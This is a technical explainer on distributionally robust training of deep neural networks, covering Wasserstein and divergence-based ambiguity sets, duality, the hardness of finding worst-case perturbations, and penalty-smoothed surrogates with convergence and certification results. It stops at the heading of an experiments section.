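# Distributionally robust training of deep neural networks with smoothed objectives

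## Training against the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) fits a model to data so that it performs acceptably under every distribution in a set, including the worst. The model is often a deep neural network, a function made of many layers of simple operations and controlled by many adjustable numbers called weights. In general, nobody can compute the worst distribution for such a network exactly, so most methods minimise a surrogate objective that is easier to compute or differentiate than the worst-case one. Many surrogates are smoothed versions of the worst-case objective, with a rounded curve replacing the sharp corners that come from taking a maximum.

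### From the average loss to the worst case

Write θ for the weights and z for a data point, for instance an image together with its label. The loss ℓ(θ; z) is a number that is large when the model with weights θ does badly on z. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the n training examples z₁, …, zₙ:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

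This average estimates the expected loss on future data, and the estimate can be wrong for two reasons. First, the sample is finite, so minimising the estimate partly fits the weights to its errors, which is called overfitting. Second, future data may come from a different distribution. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) lists shifts in the inputs, changes of domain and adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to cause a mistake. ERM does not protect against any of this. It ranks two networks with the same average training loss equally, even if only one of them would fail after a tiny change to its inputs.

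DRO replaces the single training distribution with an ambiguity set 𝒫, the set of data distributions against which the model needs protection:

minimise over θ: max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(θ; z)]

Here E_P is the average over data drawn from P. The largest expected loss over the set is the worst-case risk, and the search for the distribution that attains it is the inner maximisation. The problem depends on the choice of 𝒫. If 𝒫 contains only the training distribution P₀, which gives each example weight 1/n, the problem is ERM again. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on the data space, the worst one puts all its weight on the data point with the highest loss, so training minimises only that highest loss.

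The idea comes from operations research. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must decide how much to stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They describe it as a blend of stochastic programming and the robust optimisation that Soyster proposed in 1973. Early ambiguity sets fixed a few moments, such as the mean and variance, but very different distributions can share these, so researchers in the 2010s turned to sets of distributions close to the observed data.

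### Reweighting examples or moving them

"Close" needs a measure, and two families dominate. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still takes them as its canonical examples.

The first family consists of the φ-divergences, which measure how far one distribution reweights another. Suppose P gives weight pᵢ to training example i in place of 1/n. The ratio n·pᵢ is then the factor by which that example has gained or lost importance, and the divergence is

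D(P, P₀) = (1/n) Σ φ(n·pᵢ)

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, so that leaving every weight alone costs nothing. The choice φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The ambiguity set is the ball of all P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ.

Take a classifier that gets 20 of 100 training examples wrong. Doubling the weight of those 20 and multiplying the weight of the other 80 by 0.75 keeps the total at one and raises the error rate from 20% to 40%. The chi-squared divergence of this change is 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.25, and no other distribution within that radius gives a higher error rate. (The KL divergence of the same change is about 0.105.)

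A KL or chi-squared ball cannot include distributions that put weight on points outside the training data, because φ(t) grows faster than t and any such weight makes the divergence infinite. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticizes this restriction because it leaves out many relevant distributions. Kuhn and colleagues point out that not every φ-divergence has this restriction. Total variation and the reversed KL divergence stay finite when some weight lands on new points, so balls in those divergences can include such distributions unless the definition rules them out, as it often does.

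The Wasserstein distance belongs to the second family and measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Let c(z, z′) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from z′ to z. A transport plan specifies how much probability moves from each point to each other point to turn the first distribution into the second. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of any such plan. If c is the ordinary distance between points, this is the order-1 distance. If c is the squared distance, the square root of the result is the order-2 distance. At infinite order, only the longest move matters, however little probability moves that far.

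A Wasserstein ball around the training data contains distributions that put probability on unobserved points, which is why Sinha and colleagues credit it with a kind of robustness to unseen data. They regard φ-divergences, by contrast, as effective when the set of possible points is fixed. The Wasserstein ball also contains reweightings of the training examples, but here moving probability from one example to another uses more of the radius the farther apart the two are. Setting the transport cost between different labels to infinity stops the adversary from changing labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a radius of zero gives the average over the sample, and a radius as large as the greatest distance between any two possible points gives classical robust optimisation.

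### One budget for all examples or one for each

Work on adversarial attacks usually sets a separate budget for every example. The pointwise robust risk is the average, over examples, of the largest loss within a fixed radius r of each one:

(1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ; zᵢ + δ)

Adversarial training approximately minimises this quantity, usually using the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack to search for the worst δ. The pointwise risk equals the worst-case risk over all distributions in the infinite-order Wasserstein ball of radius r. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states this equality as a lemma and credits its proof to Staib and Jegelka and to Zhu and colleagues. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves a version with a transport distance that does not allow labels to change. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) therefore treats pointwise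 adversarial training as a special case of Wasserstein DRO.

At finite order, the examples share the budget, so the same budget can have a very different effect. Suppose a model classifies 100 examples correctly but misclassifies each one after an adversary moves it by 0.5. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

- With a pointwise radius of 0.1, no example can travel far enough, and the adversary flips none.
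- With an average movement of 0.1 (order 1), the total budget is 100 × 0.1 = 10. Each flip costs 0.5, so the adversary flips 20 examples and leaves the other 80 where they are.
- With a root-mean-square movement of 0.1 (order 2), the total of the squared movements may reach 100 × 0.01 = 1. Each flip costs 0.25, so the adversary flips 4.

The order-p adversary flips a fraction (0.1/0.5)ᵖ of the data. At order 3 this is 0.8%, which is less than one whole example, but a transport plan can move part of an example's weight. As p grows, the fraction falls to zero, which matches the pointwise result. A KL ball of any radius also gives zero, because it only reweights the examples and the model already classifies all of them correctly.

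Papers also differ in whether they take the root. Sinha and colleagues do not, so with a squared-distance cost their ρ bounds the mean squared movement, and the order-2 case above corresponds to ρ = 0.01. Setting ρ = 0.1 in that convention would allow a root-mean-square movement of about 0.32 and 40 flips. Reporting the same radius is therefore not enough to make robustness figures from a distributional method and a pointwise one comparable.

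### The duality formula

As it stands, the inner maximisation runs over all distributions in a ball, an infinite-dimensional space. For Wasserstein balls a duality theorem removes that difficulty. With W for the transport cost without any root, and for ρ > 0,

max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(θ; z)]
= min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + (1/n) Σ max over z of [ℓ(θ; z) − γ·c(z, zᵢ)] }

The number γ is the penalty per unit of transport. The square bracket is the loss at z minus the penalty for moving example zᵢ there, and the adversary chooses the z that maximizes this difference. Leaving zᵢ in place incurs no penalty, so the maximum is never below the original loss ℓ(θ; zᵢ). The term γρ is the penalty for using the whole transport budget. If γ is too small, the adversary moves examples too far and the average of the maxima is large, while if γ is too large, γρ is large. The two sides of the equation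 are equal at the γ that minimizes the sum. Any other γ still gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, which is useful when the best γ is hard to find.

The theorem can be checked on the 100 examples. An example that stays contributes 0, and one that flips contributes 1 minus γ times the distance it moves, or the squared distance at order 2. At order 1 the right-hand side is 0.1γ + max(0, 1 − 0.5γ), which is smallest at γ = 2, where it equals 0.2, or 20 examples in 100. With squared distances it is 0.01γ + max(0, 1 − 0.25γ), which is smallest at γ = 4, where it equals 0.04. Sinha and colleagues state the theorem for continuous losses, but the loss here jumps from 0 to 1. The version in Kuhn and colleagues requires only upper semicontinuity, meaning that the loss at a point is never below the limit of losses at nearby points. It therefore covers this case if a movement of exactly 0.5 already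 counts as a mistake.

The formula requires choosing one number, γ, and running a separate search for each example over the m-dimensional space of inputs (when labels stay fixed). It also avoids computing a Wasserstein distance, which can be very hard. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that computing the order-2 distance is #P-hard even between a continuous distribution and one with only two points, and no known algorithm solves #P-hard problems efficiently.

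The searches are also unnecessary when c is the ordinary distance and the loss never changes by more than K per unit of distance. With γ = K, moving a point never raises its loss by more than γ times the distance moved, so every maximum equals the original loss and the worst-case risk is at most the average training loss plus Kρ. For logistic regression and many other linear models, this bound is exact, and DRO becomes ERM with a penalty on the steepness of the loss.

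### Smoothness and stationary points

For a deep network both the minimisation over θ and the search over z usually proceed by gradient steps. The gradient is the vector of slopes of a function, and each step goes a short way downhill or uphill along it. How well this works depends on how quickly the gradient itself changes. A function f is smooth, in the sense that optimisation theory gives the word, if its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved:

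‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖

The function x² is smooth with L = 2, but |x| is not smooth because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. A training loss depends on both θ and z, and the theorem of Sinha and colleagues assumes it is smooth in both, meaning that its gradient in θ and its gradient in z each change at a limited rate when either θ or z changes.

A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. It need not be a minimum. For example, x³ has a stationary point at x = 0 that is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

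Convergence proofs for non-convex networks usually end at stationary points, and a short calculation shows why. If f is smooth with constant L, a gradient step of length ‖∇f‖/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). Since f cannot fall below its lowest value f*, the steps cannot all start from steep places. After T steps from θ₀, at least one of the points visited satisfies

‖∇f‖² ≤ 2L·(f(θ₀) − f*)/T

so that reaching a gradient of size ε takes at most about 2L·(f(θ₀) − f*)/ε² steps. Nothing in the argument uses convexity, and nothing in it says how high f is at the point it finds. For a convex function the gap closes by itself, because the function lies above each of its tangents and a flat tangent therefore marks a global minimum. The worst-case risk is convex in θ whenever the loss is, since a maximum of convex functions is convex. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, and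 gradients at the points visited cannot rule out a lower valley somewhere else. Sinha and colleagues accordingly claim minimisers in the convex case and approximate stationary points otherwise.

A worst-case objective can have kinks even when it is the maximum of smooth functions. For example, the larger of x and −x is |x|, which has a kink at zero. The gradient doesn't exist at a kink, so the usual substitute for a point with zero gradient is a Clarke stationary point. A point is Clarke stationary if zero is in the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the limits of gradients at nearby points where they exist. For |x| at zero, the limits are −1 and 1, and their convex hull is the interval from −1 to 1, which contains zero. The condition also holds for −|x| at zero, which is a maximum, so it doesn't distinguish minima from maxima.

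Piat, Fadili and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, use a rule that shows what Clarke stationarity means for robust training. The rule applies to the largest loss over all perturbations of one example within a fixed radius, provided that the loss and its gradient in θ, ∇ℓ, vary continuously. The Clarke gradients of this maximum are exactly the weighted averages of ∇ℓ over the perturbations that attain it. If two perturbations both attain the maximum and their gradients point in opposite directions, some weighted average of the two gradients is zero, so θ is Clarke stationary for that example even though neither gradient is zero.

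## Why the worst-case loss of a deep network is hard to minimise

The duality formula requires finding, for each example zᵢ, the z that maximises ℓ(θ; z) − γ·c(z, zᵢ). The pointwise robust risk requires a similar search within a radius r of the example. If the function being maximised were concave in z, gradient ascent would reach the maximum from any starting point. But the loss of a deep network is generally not concave in its input, so gradient ascent can stop at a local peak below the highest one.

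### Finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, t) for an input t. Sinha and colleagues prove that for some ReLU networks, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard even when the allowed set is a box, where each coordinate can vary within its own interval. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for many scheduling, routing and logic problems that have no known fast algorithm. The proof uses a construction by Katz and colleagues in *Reluplex* (2017), which turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

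Let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not x" is 1 − x. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if all three are false. With C clauses, the sum of these outputs is C exactly when every clause is true.

The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction has to rule those out. The term printed in *Reluplex* doesn't, because it only requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε, and every x from 0 to 1 meets that condition. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives a term that works, x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

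Now let the network output the sum of the clause terms minus the sum of these extra terms, and let the loss grow with the output. The output is at most C, and it equals C only at an input of zeros and ones that satisfies the whole formula. If every coordinate of the data point is ½ and each may move by ½, the allowed perturbations include every assignment of true and false. Finding the worst perturbation would therefore solve 3-SAT.

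The argument also applies to the penalised search in the duality formula, at least when the cost is squared distance and inputs are confined to the box, as pixel values are. All corners of the box are equally far from its centre, so the penalty is the same for every assignment. Multiplying the extra terms by at least γ keeps the maximum at a corner.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, so a program can find the exact maximum by listing the regions and solving an easy problem on each. With m inputs and k hidden layers of at most H units each, the number of regions can grow like H to the power km. Froese and colleagues show that this enumeration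 is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

These results concern the hardest networks, which trained networks may not resemble. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that the hard cases don't depend on finely tuned weights and remain hard under a little noise. He starts from 3-SAT formulas with C clauses, in which either all clauses can hold together or at most nine tenths can, and builds a one-hidden-layer network whose maximum output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can hold. The maximum therefore differs between the two cases by at least C/30. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ on every weight and bias also shifts the output by an amount proportional to C, but with probability at least 1 − e^(−C/8) the shift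 is small enough that the two cases can still be told apart. No exact method can therefore be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, though nothing guarantees that they are easy.

### Gradient ascent gives a lower bound

In practice, programs run gradient ascent on the input and keep what it finds. A small network from Soltanalian's report shows how this can fail. Two ReLUs can compute |xᵢ − xⱼ|, since this equals max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ). Take four inputs between 0 and 1, arranged in a square, and let the loss be

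|x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₄| + |x₄ − x₁|

At (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) the loss is 1.6. Gradient ascent pushes x₁ up to 1 and x₃ down to 0, but leaves x₂ and x₄ unchanged because their slopes cancel to zero. It stops at (1, 0.8, 0, 0.2) with a loss of 2, and no small move from there raises the loss. More steps wouldn't reach the true maximum of 4 at (1, 0, 1, 0), but restarting from (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2) would.

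Training lowers the loss at the perturbations that a search has found, but this loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss because the search may have missed worse perturbations. The measured loss can fall because the network has become more robust or because the search has become worse, and the training curve looks the same in both cases. Sinha and colleagues warn that iterated attacks may miss worst-case perturbations and that it is unclear whether training with them converges.

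A weak search also invalidates the guarantee from duality. Every γ gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, but only if the maximum for each example is exact. A weak search finds only a lower bound on each maximum, so the total can be above or below the true worst-case risk.

### Kinks where the worst perturbation changes

Even a perfect search would leave a problem for the descent in θ. Suppose the adversary picks u from {−1, 1} and the loss is θu. The worst choice is u = 1 when θ is positive and u = −1 when θ is negative, so the worst-case loss is

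max over u in {−1, 1} of θu = |θ|

The minimum is at θ = 0, but the slope is 1 everywhere to the right of it and −1 everywhere to the left. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, started at 0.25, visits 0.15, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and so on forever. On the smooth function θ² the slope shrinks near the minimum, and the same step size multiplies θ by 0.8 each time. The bound on the number of steps in the previous section doesn't apply, because |θ| is not smooth. A rule that stops training once the gradient is small would never take effect, since the gradient has size 1 at every point the descent visits. (A weighted average of the two slopes can pass through zero continuously, which is how a later section smooths this example.)

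Shrinking the steps over time stops the oscillation. For losses that are differentiable in θ, Piat and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent on the unsmoothed pointwise risk approaches a set of critical points, if the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the weights stay bounded. But their algorithm needs an exact worst perturbation for every example in every batch, so it still requires the NP-hard search.

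The example also shows that an inexact search can cause the descent to increase the worst-case loss. If the search returned u = 1 every time, the program would treat θ as the loss and keep decreasing it past zero. The recorded loss would fall to −1, −2 and −3 while the worst-case loss rose to 1, 2 and 3.

### Random points and grids

A program could avoid ascent by drawing N perturbations at random and keeping the one with the highest loss. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the error in the worst-case loss is at most K times the distance from the true worst perturbation to the nearest sample. But getting within distance s of every point in a ball of radius r takes at least (r/s)ᵐ samples in m dimensions. The error therefore shrinks only like N^(−1/m), and Piat and colleagues note that this rate is essentially impossible to improve.

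An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so m = 3072. Halving the error takes 2³⁰⁷² times as many points, a factor with 925 digits. Regular grids do no better, since a grid with only two values per coordinate has 2³⁰⁷² points. Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025) report in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave min-sum-max problems* that work on Wasserstein DRO often replaces the data space with a grid, and that the computation becomes prohibitive as the grid grows.

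That rate describes the least favourable loss, but random points also do badly on easy losses. Suppose the loss is linear in the input and the perturbation may have any direction, up to a fixed Euclidean length. The worst perturbation points along the gradient, so one gradient step finds it, but almost every random direction in 3072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The best of a million random draws typically achieves about 9% of the largest possible increase in the loss, and reaching half of it would take more than 10¹⁹⁰ draws.

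### Treating training as a game

Another approach gives up on solving the inner maximisation before each update. It treats the problem as a game in which θ takes a step down the gradient and the perturbation u takes a step up, both at once. The loss θu shows what can go wrong. Let u range over the whole interval from −1 to 1, which leaves the worst-case loss at |θ|. The slope in θ is u and the slope in u is θ, so with a step size of 0.1 the updates are

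θ ← θ − 0.1u
u ← u + 0.1θ

Each pair of updates multiplies θ² + u² by 1.01, so (θ, u) spirals away from the solution at (0, 0). When u reaches its limit, the spiral stops growing, but (θ, u) continues to circle and |θ| swings between 0 and roughly 1. Each variable's update is based on the other's current value, which has changed by the time the update takes effect.

This loss is linear in each variable, and known methods stop the cycling in such cases. Deep networks give games that are neither convex in θ nor concave in u, and much less is known about how to solve these. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, find that a broad class of algorithms can converge to sets that contain no stationary point, even in two-dimensional problems that differ only slightly from θu. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence,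 Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study games in which each player controls the input of a smooth function that feeds into a simple game like this one. They prove that descent-ascent can cycle, and that it can also settle at false solutions from a set of starting points with positive volume, so this can happen from a random start.

Even a local solution is hard to find. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020) write in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* that gradient methods can converge to local solutions when the game is non-degenerate but often fail otherwise. Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022) wrote in *STay-ON-the-Ridge* that no known method based on gradient descent was guaranteed to reach even a local solution of a general smooth game. They proposed a method that does reach one, but it needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation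 for a network with millions of weights.

These results prove what can happen in some games, but they don't measure how often it happens when someone trains an image classifier. Adversarial training also usually takes several ascent steps before each descent step, which makes it less like the simultaneous game, although more ascent steps only help if they lead to the right perturbation.

Suppose the players do settle. Liu and colleagues point out that a stationary point of the game can lie far from any local minimiser of the worst-case loss, because the conditions for it ignore the order of the two problems. The worst-case loss judges each θ by the best reply to it over the whole range of u, while stationarity looks only at slopes near the current pair. For example, let u range from −1 to 1 and take the loss

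θ² − u² + (4 − 2θ)u³

At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, and small changes in θ raise the loss while small changes in u lower it, so descent on θ and ascent on u both stay there. With θ at 0, ascent from any positive u below 1/6 returns to u = 0. The recorded loss there is 0, but u = 1 gives a loss of 3. For θ up to 1.5, the loss is highest at u = 1, so the worst-case loss is θ² − 2θ + 3, which has its minimum of 2 at θ = 1. Training would settle at θ = 0 even though increasing θ towards 1 would lower the worst-case loss. Larger coefficients can put the minimiser arbitrarily far from θ = 0.

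The game also grows with the data, because each training example needs its own perturbation. Liu and colleagues estimate that storing them all roughly doubles the memory for the data. Some researchers instead share one perturbation across all examples, but this changes the problem. If the perturbation u ranges from −1 to 1, and one example has loss θu and another has loss −θu, the average worst-case loss is |θ| with separate perturbations. With a shared perturbation it is zero for every θ, so training has nothing to minimise.

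### Why convex reformulations stop at linear models

For some models, the inner maximisation has a closed form. In logistic regression, with a label y of −1 or 1 and an input x, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y·θᵀx)). Its slope in x never exceeds ‖θ‖, the length of θ, and approaches ‖θ‖ as x moves far onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. With an order-1 Wasserstein budget ρ, fixed labels and unbounded inputs, the adversary can gain almost ‖θ‖ per unit of transport by moving a tiny share of the probability a very long way. The worst-case risk therefore equals the bound from the previous section, the average loss plus Kρ, with K = ‖θ‖, and this bound is convex in θ.

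This argument fails at several points for a deep network. The bound needs K, the greatest steepness of the loss in the input. Froese and colleagues show that computing the greatest steepness of even the network's output, rather than its loss, is NP-hard with a single hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives an easy-to-compute upper bound, but it can be far too high. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, x) is zero everywhere, but its product bound is 2. Even an exact K would usually overstate the risk, because a network may be steep only in a small region, whereas the logistic loss stays steep however far the adversary moves the input.

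Liu and colleagues describe another convex reformulation, for losses that are the maximum of finitely many functions, each concave in the input. In principle this covers a ReLU network with a piecewise linear loss, since any continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of linear functions, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. But the number of pieces can be enormous, as large as the number of linear regions. Their coefficients are also products of weights from different layers, so the problem remains non-convex in θ even after the reformulation removes the search over z.

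KL and chi-squared balls avoid the hard search over inputs because the inner maximisation is over example weights. The expected loss is linear in these weights, so the maximisation is concave however complicated the network is. The main difficulty with these balls is that small batches give biased gradients, as a later section explains.

### What a surrogate must provide

A useful surrogate needs a gradient that takes a reasonable amount of computation and doesn't require finding the exact worst perturbation for an arbitrary network. It also needs a known bound on its distance from the original objective, so that its value bounds the worst-case risk. Training on perturbations from gradient ascent provides a gradient but no such bound. Exact maximisation has no error but is infeasible in general. Keeping the worst of N random points provides both a gradient and an error bound, but for any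 practical N the bound is too loose to be useful for images.

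## Making the search for perturbations concave with a transport penalty

Sinha and colleagues make the search tractable by giving up control of the radius. The duality formula starts from a chosen ρ and minimises over γ. They fix γ instead and minimise the average of the penalised maxima:

minimise over θ: F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ψ(θ; zᵢ)
where ψ(θ; z₀) = max over z of [ℓ(θ; z) − γ·c(z, z₀)]

The term γρ drops out because it doesn't depend on θ. A larger γ increases the penalty for moving an example, so the network gains less robustness, but the search gets easier. Above a certain γ, the search objective has only one peak, and gradient ascent reaches it from any starting point.

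### Why a large penalty leaves one peak

The argument needs a loss that is smooth in the input. Let L_zz be the most by which the gradient of ℓ in z can change per unit of distance. A Taylor expansion then limits how far the loss can rise above its tangent at any point z:

ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ(z) + ∇ℓ(z)·(z′ − z) + (L_zz/2)‖z′ − z‖²

The transport cost must curve upwards at least as fast as half the squared distance:

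c(z′, z₀) ≥ c(z, z₀) + ∇c(z, z₀)·(z′ − z) + ½‖z′ − z‖²

Write f(z) for the penalised loss ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z₀). Multiplying the second inequality by γ and subtracting it from the first gives

f(z′) ≤ f(z) + ∇f(z)·(z′ − z) − ((γ − L_zz)/2)‖z′ − z‖²

If γ is greater than L_zz, f is strongly concave, meaning that it falls below each of its tangents by an amount that grows with the squared distance from the point of tangency. Any point where ∇f is zero is therefore the global maximum, because the tangent there is flat and f is lower everywhere else.

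The cost ½‖z − z₀‖² meets the condition exactly. The squared distance without the ½, which Sinha and colleagues use in their experiments, has twice the curvature, so γ > L_zz/2 is enough. The ordinary distance fails because it grows linearly along any ray from z₀ and so has no curvature in that direction. The argument therefore doesn't cover order-1 Wasserstein balls.

The concavity guarantee doesn't cover ReLU networks either. Two ReLUs can compute |z|, which isn't smooth and so has no finite L_zz. With z₀ = 0, the penalised loss |z| − γz²/2 has two peaks, at 1/γ and −1/γ, however large γ is. Sinha and colleagues recommend replacing ReLUs with sigmoids or exponential linear units (ELUs). An ELU outputs t for positive t and eᵗ − 1 otherwise, so its slope approaches 1 from both sides of zero.

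### How far an example can move

With the cost ½‖z − z₀‖² and a step size of 1/γ, each step of gradient ascent reduces to

z ← z₀ + ∇ℓ(z)/γ

Each step multiplies the distance to the peak by at most L_zz/γ. At the peak, the update leaves z unchanged, so its distance from z₀ is ‖∇ℓ(z)‖/γ. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, no example moves farther than K/γ, which is less than K/L_zz whenever γ > L_zz, as the guarantee requires.

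For a single example at z₀ = 0, let the loss be a·sin z, where a is positive. The slope is a·cos z and changes at a rate of at most a, so L_zz = a. The worst point solves a·cos z = γz.

- At γ = 2a the worst point is z ≈ 0.45, at a transport cost of 0.10. Gradient ascent from zero visits 0.500, 0.439, 0.453, 0.450 and 0.450.
- At γ = a, the edge of the guarantee, the worst point is z ≈ 0.74, at a cost of 0.27. Ascent visits 1.00, 0.54, 0.86, 0.65 and 0.79, so after five steps it is still off by about 0.05.
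- The loss itself peaks at z = π/2 ≈ 1.57, which costs 1.23. The worst point only approaches it as γ falls towards zero.

The search may still work outside the guarantee, which requires γ above L_zz. In this example, it keeps a single peak until γ falls to about a/3, but nobody can read off such a threshold for a real network. Requiring γ above L_zz limits the guarantee to small perturbations, up to about K/L_zz, which is roughly the distance over which the gradient could change by as much as its maximum size. The transport penalty keeps the adversary from reaching inputs farther away, even if their loss is much higher.

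### The algorithm and its convergence theorem

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example z₀.
2. Starting from z₀, run gradient ascent on ℓ(θ; z) − γ·c(z, z₀) and call the result ẑ.
3. Move θ a short way down the gradient of ℓ(θ; ẑ), treating ẑ as fixed.

The third step can ignore the dependence of ẑ on θ. At an exact maximum, the gradient of the penalised loss with respect to z is zero, so a small change in ẑ has no first-order effect on the maximum value. The gradient of ψ with respect to θ is therefore the gradient of ℓ with respect to θ, evaluated at ẑ.

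Strong concavity also removes the kinks of the previous section. Take the loss θu again, but let u take any value at a cost of ½u² for leaving zero. The worst u is θ/γ, which passes smoothly through zero instead of jumping from −1 to 1, and the surrogate is θ²/(2γ) instead of |θ|. In general the surrogate is smooth in θ with constant

L_ψ = L_θθ + L_θz·L_zθ/(γ − L_zz)

Here L_θθ bounds how fast the gradient in θ changes as θ changes, L_θz bounds how fast it changes as z changes, and L_zθ bounds how fast the gradient in z changes as θ changes. The fraction appears because the worst point moves when θ changes. It moves by at most L_zθ/(γ − L_zz) per unit of change in θ, and each unit it moves changes the gradient in θ by at most L_θz.

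For losses that are not convex in θ, Sinha and colleagues prove that after T steps

(1/T) Σ E‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ √(8·V·L_ψ·Δ/T) + 2·L_θz²·η/(γ − L_zz)

where:

- Δ is at least the gap between F at the starting weights and the lowest value of F.
- V is an upper bound on the variance of the gradient that comes from drawing examples at random.
- η is the error of the inner search: ẑ has a penalised loss within η of the maximum.
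- The step size is constant, at √(2Δ/(L_ψ·V·T)).

The proof drops a factor that is close to 1 only when the step size is much smaller than 1/L_ψ, so the bound applies to long runs.

The first term on the right shrinks like 1/√T, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex function. This is slower than the 1/T rate of gradient descent with exact gradients. The bound is on the squared size of the gradient, so halving the gradient takes about 16 times as many steps.

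The other term doesn't shrink with more training. Strong concavity puts ẑ within √(2η/(γ − L_zz)) of the true worst point. The gradient in θ is then off by at most L_θz times that distance, and squaring this bound gives the term. Since ascent converges geometrically, a few more ascent steps greatly reduce η. Both terms grow without limit as γ falls towards L_zz, where the theorem stops applying, so its guarantee is already weak when γ is slightly above L_zz.

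The theorem concerns F, in which γ is chosen beforehand and training determines the radius. Let ρ̂ be the average transport cost of the worst points at the final weights. The γ used in training is then optimal in the duality formula for the worst-case risk with radius ρ̂. If no other γ is optimal, this risk has the same gradient in θ as F at those weights, so training approaches a stationary point of the worst-case risk as well.

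### A certificate for the worst-case loss

After training, the surrogate also gives a bound on performance under distributions near the one that generated the data. If the loss is bounded, then with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ over the draw of n training examples,

largest expected loss within ρ of the true distribution ≤ γρ + F(θ) + error(n, t)

The bound holds for every θ, ρ and γ at once. It is tightest at ρ = ρ̂, where γρ̂ + F(θ) equals the average loss over the training examples after each has moved to its worst point. This average is exactly the worst-case risk around the training data, so the certificate differs from that risk only by the statistical error.

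In the sine example, the bound loosens at other radii. With a = 1 and γ = 2, F is 0.23, so the certificate is 0.23 + 2ρ. At ρ = 0.10 this gives 0.44, which equals the true worst case. At ρ = 0.27 it gives 0.78, while the true worst case is 0.67. At ρ = 1.23, the transport cost of reaching the peak, it gives 2.70, although the loss never exceeds 1.

A certificate on the loss also limits the error rate. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. When the network predicts the wrong label, this probability is at most one half, so each mistake has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. A certificate of 0.1 therefore limits the error rate to about 14%.

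The statistical error is a more serious problem. It falls like 1/√n but grows with the number of functions needed to approximate everything the network can represent. For a network with d weights, Sinha and colleagues obtain a rate of √(d/n). They concede that the bound may be too large to be practical in security-critical applications, and they omit the statistical error when they plot the certificate. A similar argument shows that the average transport cost on the training set is close to its value on new data, also at a rate of √(d/n).

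A certificate for a fixed set of test examples avoids this term, because duality holds exactly for any set of points. With squared distance as the cost, γρ plus the average surrogate on the test set bounds both the worst-case risk around those examples and the average loss when an attacker may move each one by up to √ρ. The certificate covers only those examples with their assigned labels, and it still requires computing the inner maxima exactly.

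### Experiments with two-dimensional data, digits and a balancing task

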